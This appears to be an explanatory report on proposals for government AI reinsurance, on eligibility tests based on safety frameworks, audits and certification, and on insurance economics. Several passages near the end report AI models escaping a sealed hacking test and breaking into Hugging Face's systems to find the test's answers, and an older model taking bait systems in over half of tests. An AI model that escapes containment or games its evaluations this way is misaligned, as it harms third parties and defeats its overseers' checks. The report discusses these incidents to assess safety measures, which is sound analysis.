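# Safety Frameworks, Audits and Certification as Eligibility Tests for Public AI Reinsurance

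## What public AI reinsurance would be, and what an eligibility test does

Public AI reinsurance is a proposed arrangement in which a government would pay part of the largest losses caused by artificial intelligence, above what private insurers and the AI industry can cover. The United States already has schemes of this kind for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. Several authors want one for AI, and some of them would add an eligibility test, which limits the scheme to developers who meet a safety condition, such as publishing a safety framework, passing an outside audit or holding a certificate. No government is known to have enacted such a scheme by December 2026, so most evidence about its parts comes from older programmes and the private insurance market.

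### How one loss splits into layers

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the losses of the few who claim. To survive a bad year, it buys its own insurance, called reinsurance, usually from a larger company that spreads its risks over many countries and kinds of business. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what insurers, reinsurers and the industry can cover. It is public reinsurance if it insures insurers or an industry pool, with set terms and sometimes a premium.

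Suppose a widely used AI model has a flaw that corrupts records at thousands of hospitals and banks, and courts hold its developer liable for $30 billion. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes a sketch from an insurance-industry report with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The split below is illustrative and follows that scale.

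| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | The developer, as its deductible | $100 million |
| $100 million to $500 million | The developer's insurer, which recovers some of it from reinsurers | $400 million |
| $500 million to $20 billion | A pool funded by all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models | $19.5 billion |
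| Above $20 billion | The state | $10 billion |

A $300 million loss would stop in the second row, so neither the pool nor the state would pay. Public money covers only tail risk, the risk of a very unlikely and very large loss. Awkwardly, past the first $100 million, the developer that caused the damage pays no more than its competitors, because the pool's bill falls on all of them.

### The nuclear model

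The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on nuclear accidents, works roughly this way. The current figures come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The owners of each reactor site buy $500 million of private liability insurance, for an average of about $1.5 million a year in 2025. If an accident costs the public more than the insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer could provide about $15 billion. Owners pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident.

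A 5% surcharge on the second layer brings the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), which is the limit of the industry's liability. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so the second layer would raise at most about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to collect in full.

For large reactors, the Act sets aside no public money for damages above the industry's layers. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act does not name a source of funds. The federal government makes firm commitments in two other cases. For reactors under 100 megawatts, it pays damages above the required insurance up to a total of $560 million. For contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, it covers their full liability, which is capped at $16.6 billion.

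Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares reactor owners the cost of the worst accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, press accounts put public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, above $90 billion, while liability for a similar accident at an American site would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims have an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Past accidents cannot settle the dispute, because none has exhausted the first layer. The largest claims, from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, totaled about $71 million.

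Price-Anderson has a safety test, but it is separate from the insurance terms. Only reactors with an NRC licence get the protection, and the NRC both limits the owner's liability and decides whether the reactor may run. Licensed owners pay equally into the second layer, whatever their safety records.

### The terrorism model

The terrorism programme has no equivalent of the reactor licence. Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and insurers then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Building projects stalled because lenders required the cover. In late 2002 Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and the government to share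 the largest losses.

The federal terrorism insurance programme pays only after the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. The event must also cause more than $5 million in losses, and losses across the industry must exceed $200 million, according to Insurance Journal. Insurers bear a deductible and a co-payment. The programme has never paid out, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. It expires at the end of 2027. Both houses of Congress passed seven-year extensions in 2026, but Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported in late September that the bills still differed on key thresholds.

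All of these terms concern the event or the insurer. The owner of an office tower does not have to install barriers or pass an inspection before the federal share applies. This is partly reasonable, because the owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. But an AI developer has a great deal of influence over what its model can do and how carefully it tests the model before release, so the terrorism programme is a doubtful guide to who should qualify for public AI reinsurance.

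### Why private cover for AI is thin

Much of the AI cover that businesses have today is accidental. It comes from general liability, professional and cyber policies that insurers wrote and priced without AI in mind. The trade calls this silent cover, and insurers are now preparing to remove it. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One filing, by the insurer W. R. Berkley, would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could void the cover. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG, which also filed, has no current plans to use its own.

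Existing policies that explicitly cover AI have low limits, which CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

The main obstacle to larger coverage limits is correlation. Insurance works when losses are roughly independent, so that customers don't all claim at once. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), and a defect in one of those models could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that this concentration is the only truly new insurability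 problem among the hardest cases it identifies. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, which may not match what they would pay on a claim.

Insurers also have little loss data, and the losses on record range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's settlement. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks this concern is overstated, because every new risk starts without a record. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout worries more about the speed of change. He and his colleagues write that the length of task AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may involve systems that customers no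 longer use.

Some of these accounts come from interested parties. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and the CSIS paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that devised the licensed-verifier scheme the paper recommends. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, disputed the diagnosis in May 2026. They argued that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about losses such as those from a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy. But the case for a backstop rests on correlated catastrophes, for which even Trout and colleagues, who think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, expect the market to need government help.

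### What can go wrong once someone else pays

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A developer deciding whether to spend another month testing a model for dangerous abilities weighs the delay against the damage it might have to pay for. A backstop reduces the developer's share of that damage, and so its reason to keep testing. The terrorism programme may have had this effect even though the insured had little control over the risk. According to CSIS's summary, Trout and colleagues regard the programme as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence of moral hazard.

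Adverse selection comes earlier, when customers decide whether to buy. If a pool charges every developer the same price, it is the best deal for those who know their controls are weak. A careful developer with plenty of cash may instead insure itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks. Its departure leaves the pool riskier, which raises the price and drives out the next most careful member. Price-Anderson avoids this by enrolling every large reactor.

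A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. If an AI start-up has $5 billion, an accident that causes $5 billion in damage would bankrupt it. Its owners would lose no more from one that causes $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no additional reason to prevent the larger disaster. Victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining losses. This complicates the worry about moral hazard, because cover can make a developer less careful only about losses it would otherwise have had to pay. Those make up a small share of extreme losses for a start-up, but a much larger share for a company with Google's balance sheet.

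Trout argues that an insurer with its own money at stake can improve matters despite moral hazard, because AI companies already have poor reasons to take care. They are racing one another, and much of the benefit of their safety research goes to rivals. He is responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Their history of cyber insurance describes insurers that competed on price and breadth of cover and asked few hard questions about security. Both sides can be right about different insurers. They disagree about whether an insurer can tell how careful its customer is and will act on what it learns. A state that offers reinsurance would have the same difficulty judging care and acting on that judgement.

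### Gate, price and policy condition

An insurer can use information about a customer's safety in three ways. It can use it as an eligibility test, to decide whether to sell cover at all. AIUC, for example, insures only customers certified against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. The insurer can instead use the information to set the price, as American fire insurers do when they grade how strictly a town enforces its building code and charge accordingly. Or it can write a duty into the contract, called a policy condition, and refuse to pay if the customer breaks it, for example by acting recklessly. A policy condition takes effect only after the loss.

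Policy conditions work badly in a public backstop. By the time the state refuses a claim, the developer may be bankrupt, and the people it harmed bear the loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must instead give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so that victims are paid. At the Department of Energy's sites, the government covers the contractor's liability but can separately fine the contractor for safety violations, and employees who knowingly break nuclear safety rules can face prosecution. An eligibility test can also leave victims without public money, but the developer learns beforehand whether it qualifies and has time to respond.

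An eligibility test determines whether coverage is available, while a risk-based premium adjusts the price of coverage to the insured's expected losses. Both can use the same evidence, which in proposals for AI usually takes three forms.

A published safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether a developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. Certification is a formal finding by a recognised body that a developer or system meets a standard, and it has a defined legal or commercial effect. In some schemes, the certifying body is a private one with a government licence.

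A developer that trains a large model and sells a customer-service agent built on it could publish a safety framework without letting any outsider check it. It could publish nothing and hire a firm to examine how it guards the model against theft, because a large client asked, and send the report only to that client. Or it could submit only the agent to a certifying body, which would run its own tests on the product and issue a certificate without examining the company. AIUC-1, for example, covers the safety and reliability of agents. Outside evaluators check against it every quarter, and certification can give access to insurance, but a certified developer may still have told nobody what it would do if its next model could help someone build a biological weapon.

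## The proposals and the argument for attaching safety conditions

Five proposals published between 2024 and 2026 would have a government backstop the worst AI losses. They differ on who pays before the government does and on what a developer owes in return.

### Five ways to put the state behind AI losses

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) comes closest to proposing an eligibility test. It would require every frontier developer to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", and federal reinsurance would cover extreme losses. Stetler wants "adaptive eligibility criteria", presumably ones that change with the technology, and hopes they will turn safety practices into standards that insurers can use. Stetler also expects the scheme to reveal emerging threats earlier.

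Stetler proposes this as an alternative to licensing, but the difference may be small in practice. If the law requires insurance, and insurers will sell it only with federal reinsurance behind them, a developer who fails the criteria can't legally operate.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers directly, without private insurers. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster is in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a run of a certain size at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

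Nobody can check such an estimate against events, because the disaster may never happen. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score when it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log₂ (actual share of respondents ÷ predicted share)

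Suppose 40% of experts call a disaster likely, when the group predicted that only 20% would. Their answer scores log₂(2), or 1. The other 60% gave an answer that the group expected from 80%, so they score log₂(0.75), about −0.4. The method favours honesty because respondents who privately think the risk is high have more reason than others to think that view is common, so they should expect it to be more common than the group predicts. This holds only if most of the others also answer honestly.

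Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would outnumber them with independent experts, fine collusion, and exclude each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. A developer could still gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks. The method also rewards sincere opinions even when they are wrong, so the fee will reflect any blind spot that most experts share.

The fee has another weakness, which Trout criticises in the old federal fees for nuclear indemnity. Those fees multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so they gave its owner no reason to take care once the plant was designed. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question mentions no other factor. Unless the experts also judge each developer's precautions, the cheapest way to lower the fee is to train a smaller model.

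The fees would fund safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that many developers need but none would pay for alone.

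Trout's scheme has no safety test. A careless developer pays more, at least in principle, but remains covered. Its only obligation besides paying is to take part in the latest survey.

Two years later, Trout and colleagues, writing with insurers and researchers from AI companies, suggest that the government could ask for something in return for promising in advance to pay. It could set security requirements or transparency rules, or charge premiums that fund programmes to manage AI-caused disruption. They think private markets can just about cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. To add capacity, they suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. The state could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, which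 no private evaluator could produce. Trout and colleagues don't say whether a developer who broke the security or transparency rules would lose its cover.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, treats the backstop and the safety check as separate. He wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but first collect data on AI incidents, because nobody can decide where public money should start without loss figures. The law would also have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Allen cites as a warning the roughly $1.4 billion dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024.

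Allen also recommends independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. They are meant to let insurers see how a customer uses AI, and under the state laws he cites, passing the checks gives a stronger position in court. Each of his recommendations can be adopted on its own, so a developer could skip verification and still have the backstop.

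Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would give the verifier's job to insurers. The government would set a minimum amount of liability insurance for developers and check that insurers can pay. The insurers would judge safety, write rules into their policies and charge more where the risk is hard to assess. The requirement would cover only losses that private capital can cover. For larger losses, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share, with public money above that, as in the terrorism programme. His safety conditions are therefore in the private contract and the public layer has none of its own, although a developer that no insurer will accept would be breaking the law well before any loss reached the public layer.

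The law-review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes another plan modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. The plan includes a pricing method and oversight, and it would cover uses such as health care and self-driving vehicles.

| Proposal | Who pays, from the bottom up | What the developer must do | Is safety compliance a condition of public cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
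| Stetler | Private insurers, an industry pool, the federal government | Buy private insurance and meet the eligibility criteria | Yes |
| Trout (2024) | The government, funded by developers' fees | Pay for each training run and answer the survey | No, but estimated risk sets the fee |
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers, other private capital, the government | Possibly meet security or transparency rules, or pay premiums | Suggested, with the consequences left open |
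| CSIS | The developer and its insurers, an industry pool, the federal government | Carry its share of the lower layers | No, verification is a separate scheme |
| Weil | Private insurers, all frontier developers, the government | Buy a minimum amount of liability insurance | No, but private insurers may set safety terms |

### China's state-backed cover

The Chinese government is the most active in expanding AI insurance, with the aim of speeding up AI adoption. According to CSIS, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology on March 2, 2026. The guidelines make AI a priority, along with chips, quantum technology and several other fields. They also call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China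 already sells policies covering claims that AI-generated content infringed a copyright, misused someone's image or damaged a reputation.

In August, officials were exploring insurance pools for several advanced technologies, according to China Daily's *China advances push for sectoral insurance pools* (2026). In September, Shanghai asked local insurers to build products for every stage of technological innovation, as Yicai Global's *Shanghai Encourages Insurers to Create Products Covering Entire Tech Innovation Chain* (2026) reported.

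China's first comprehensive insurance plan for AI application risks came out in October, at the Financial Street Forum in Beijing. It covers harm to third parties and the AI provider's own costs. The insurer sets the premium based on where the customer uses the AI, what content it generates and how much data it handles each day, according to *AI“专属保险”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

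These accounts mention no safety framework, audit or certificate that a company must have before state support applies. The October plan's three questions sort customers by exposure, much as a car insurer asks about mileage, and reveal little about how carefully the company built its system. The accounts also don't describe an open-ended state promise to pay for an AI catastrophe. The Chinese measures are therefore better evidence of a government encouraging ordinary insurance than of a conditional backstop.

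### What the case for conditions needs

An eligibility test is worth having if five things are true.

1. The state will bear extreme AI losses whether or not it has promised to.
2. Developers want formal cover enough to change their behaviour to get it.
3. Some practices that outsiders can observe lower the risk of catastrophe.
4. Someone can verify that a developer follows those practices.
5. The state would really refuse cover to a developer who failed.

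The argument for attaching safety conditions to public reinsurance depends on five assumptions. The first is that the state cannot stay out, since otherwise it would have less need to offer cover. The second is that developers want the cover enough to try to meet the conditions. Third, the required practices must be useful, or the test would only produce paperwork. Fourth, compliance must be verifiable, or developers could pass by submitting well-written documents. Fifth, the state must be willing to refuse cover to developers that fail the test, or the cover would be unconditional in practice.

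Weil supports the premise about useful practices by arguing that measures that reduce everyday losses, such as tighter security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents, also reduce the chance of the worst losses. He cites the July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for a hacking test in a sealed environment, and the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Nobody suffered serious harm, but the same kinds of failure could matter in a real catastrophe. Whether outsiders can verify such precautions depends on what developers let auditors see, and a state's past behaviour helps show whether it would refuse cover.

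### Would the state pay anyway?

Trout points out that a government can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. It therefore already carries the risk, without charging for it or setting terms. The prospect of a bailout limits what a company stands to lose, a distortion that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls charity hazard. A formal backstop would at least let the government collect a premium and ask for precautions.

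The aftermath of September 11 shows how the pressure builds. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They attribute most of the rest to changes in consumer behavior caused by fear, and think insurers' sudden retreat made matters worse. AI could create similar pressure. By one estimate they cite, the leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

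But a government could pay the victims and let the developer go bankrupt. Trout's argument is much stronger for paying victims than for paying the developer's debts, unless the developer itself is too important to lose. The nuclear case is also ambiguous, because the federal government used to indemnify large reactors for a fee, but the law no longer firmly commits it to pay above the industry's layers of coverage.

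No government would pay for everything, either. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Weil and Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, while the terrorism programme is capped at $100 billion a year. Trout concedes that in an existential catastrophe, neither the government nor the developer could pay its debts. So the premise is roughly right for losses in the tens or hundreds of billions. Above that, the victims would bear much of the cost whatever the law required.

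Nobody knows how often AI will cause losses of that size. The terrorism programme could offer a way to learn more. Since 2017 the US Treasury has required all but the smallest participating insurers to complete an annual survey, which includes estimating what an imagined attack would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses above $240 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for a version for AI. The exercise would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. But it would estimate only the damage from a scenario, not how likely the scenario is.

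Some scholars doubt that AI insurance needs special help. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to develop as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also object to treating AI as a single problem. Courts have long dealt with bodily injury and property damage, for example, and difficulty insuring some other kind of AI loss need not affect those claims.

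Allen replies in the CSIS paper that three of his four recommendations would only improve information and standards, so the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect would arrive years sooner. The fourth is the backstop, which he writes would never trigger and would cost nothing if Abraham and Sharkey are right.

The first half of the reply is persuasive, since cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The second half isn't quite right, because a promise can change behaviour before anyone collects on it. The terrorism programme, for example, may have encouraged moral hazard without ever paying a claim. A free guarantee also helps a company raise money, because investors know that somebody else will cover the worst losses.

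The success of cyber insurance doesn't settle the argument about catastrophes, either. One $30 billion loss, the size of the hospital and bank example, would be almost twice the figure Abraham and Sharkey give for the whole US cyber insurance business. They could be right about nearly every AI claim that reaches a court, and the state could still have to pay the one claim that is too large for any insurer.

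### What a developer gains from cover

Suppose a developer faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Its insurers and the industry pool would pay the first $20 billion, which leaves $80 billion. Ignore the developer's own share of the lower layers. What public cover is worth to the developer in an average year is then roughly

p × q × min(A, E)

Here *p* is the yearly probability of the accident, *q* is the chance that a court holds the developer liable, *A* is the most its owners could lose, and *E* is the loss above the private and industry layers. The term min(*A*, *E*) is the smaller of *A* and *E*. Assume for now that liability is certain, so *q* is 1.

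A company worth $300 billion could lose the full $80 billion, so public cover is worth $80 million a year to it. A start-up worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so the same cover is worth $5 million a year to it. If passing the safety test costs $50 million a year, the larger company will pay and the start-up will decline the cover.

The state's expected cost is $80 million a year in both cases. With the start-up, $75 million of that benefits people who would otherwise go unpaid, and $5 million benefits the owners. If the state refuses cover, the people the start-up might harm therefore lose 15 times as much as its owners do. The start-up would barely worry about a refusal, and officials would find it hard to defend after an accident.

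The sums leave out some reasons to want cover. Business customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. A company may also accept a condition because it wants the certificate for its own sake. Allen gives the example of ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that became a named policyholder of AIUC in February 2026. Its purchase shows that a developer will accept AIUC's certification checks to get cover. But AIUC's policies cover at most $50 million, far below the losses a public backstop would address, and ElevenLabs' customers could ask to see the results of the checks.

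Frontier developers have carried on with much less insurance than they might need. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance also didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The gap may well worry Anthropic's investors, but the company has kept building frontier models.

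If the state will pay anyway, developers also have less reason to want formal cover. A developer that expects a free rescue has little reason to spend $50 million a year qualifying for a promised one. To change this, the state would have to make formal cover better than the rescue, for example by paying the developer's debts under formal cover but compensating only the victims in a rescue. That would make the backstop more generous to the company that caused the harm.

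### Compulsory insurance and strict liability

Weil argues that developers won't buy cover for the largest catastrophes on their own, because they could never pay those judgments anyway. If the law makes cover a condition of training or selling frontier models, a developer that fails the eligibility test can't do business. The start-up in the example would then weigh the $50 million against the value of its whole business, and would probably pay. Making insurance compulsory strengthens the test more than any increase in the amount of cover.

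The requirement to insure has to extend to the layer of cover where the test applies. Weil's requirement stops at what private insurers can pay, so a separate test for public cover would still have little influence on a poor developer. Trout makes joining the public scheme compulsory, so a developer can't avoid a high fee by going uninsured.

Trout warns in his 2025 article against a broad insurance requirement that covers routine losses and lets companies meet it however they like. A developer could then use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. No outsider would have money at stake, so nobody would have a new reason to check the developer's work. Trout recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophic losses, a ban on pure captives and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

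Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that a mutual insurer for frontier AI enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. All three work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Experience in nuclear power gives the idea some support, as the plant owners' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has helped the industry police itself.

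Compulsory insurance also makes errors in the test more serious, because the state could shut down a safe company or allow a dangerous one to operate. Weil accepts that some developers will have to slow down because they can't afford the premium, and thinks this is how the system should work. That is reasonable if the insurer has judged the risk well, but Weil himself doubts that premiums will reflect the risk of the rarest disasters. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little more reason to worry about it than a paid auditor does.

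Liability law changes the *q* in the sum. Victims have to show that the developer was careless under a negligence rule, but only that it caused the harm under strict liability. US law on harm caused by AI models is unsettled. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules, but that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay. In China, the Supreme People's Court said in September 2026 that liability for harm by generative AI generally depends on fault, though a company can't excuse itself by saying that a machine wrote the content.

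If the $300 billion company thinks a court would hold it liable only one time in four, public cover is worth $20 million a year to it instead of $80 million, so it will no longer pay $50 million to qualify. Strict liability would bring the value back up, giving rich developers some incentive to meet the test. It would barely change the incentive for the start-up, whose gain can't exceed $5 million even if it is certain to be held liable, so compulsory insurance is needed for poor developers.

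Trout and colleagues argue that strict liability would also lead insurers to spend their effort on preventing accidents instead of on legal defences. They suggest making liability exclusive, so that victims may sue only one designated party, such as the developer. Trout finds that no-fault and exclusive liability are the best fit for using insurance as a form of regulation. But strict liability removes one reason to pass an audit. Under a negligence rule, a developer can show the audit report to a court as evidence of care. Under strict liability, care doesn't affect the verdict, so the report's main financial value is that it qualifies the developer for cover.

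Friedman instead proposes that if a frontier developer couldn't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each one is. He would estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. In most cases the others would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money, which limits moral hazard. The scheme would use no public money, and it would work only if courts regularly held developers liable.

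If his scheme were combined with a backstop, public cover above the industry's share would cap what each company could owe for a rival's accident, so even a developer with an excellent record would want the cover. The rich companies would also want the start-up to pass the safety test, since they would pay for its failures. They might help it meet the standard, or lobby for a standard it couldn't afford to meet, which would remove both the risk and the competitor.

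## Published safety frameworks as a test

The easiest condition a government could set for developers to meet is publishing a safety framework, since most frontier developers already have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean firm Naver. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A scheme that required only a document would exclude hardly anyone, so its value depends on what the document has to contain and who checks it.

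### What a framework contains

The developer lists the kinds of catastrophe it will watch for, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each one it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the danger becomes serious. It ties safeguards to each threshold and names the people who decide whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for such a model include filters that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate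 and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's model Astra crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework, "Critical", in August 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

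On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra might be at this level, and began monitoring all of the model's use of software tools. Astra then got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. It might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold.

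OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards would stop both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and left nearby systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that halt suspicious activity, limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

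The framework clearly had some force, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for weeks. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, ran them and judged the result. Other safeguards have to catch the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, and an outsider can't tell what failure rate would have stopped the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that the 2025 framework sets almost no requirements for how reliable its safeguards must be.

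### Four meanings of "has a safety framework"

A law that made cover depend on having a safety framework could mean any of four things.

| What the scheme asks | What officials would examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published a framework? | Its website | The document may commit it to nothing |
| Does the framework have a minimum content? | The text, against a list | The developer may ignore it |
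| Does the developer follow it? | Records, staff and systems | The commitments may be too weak |
| Does following it keep risk below a set level? | The model's abilities and safeguards, against a limit | Nobody may be able to measure the risk well enough |

The last row matters most to taxpayers and is the hardest to check. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the main claims about misaligned models use terms such as "low" and "very unlikely", but a state that has to set money aside for a rare disaster would need numerical estimates.

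The Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can satisfy the first three rows and fail the last. When its models escaped from their hacking test, OpenAI had a published framework with thresholds, safeguards and a decision process. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It reports no breach of the framework, but concludes that the company needed to go beyond it.

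If OpenAI did follow its rules, the rules left out a real danger. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they were off during the test. A backstop would have to pay for a catastrophe whether it began in such a test or with a customer.

### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

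Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Governments had moved slowly. The RAND research institute had judged the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic also feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

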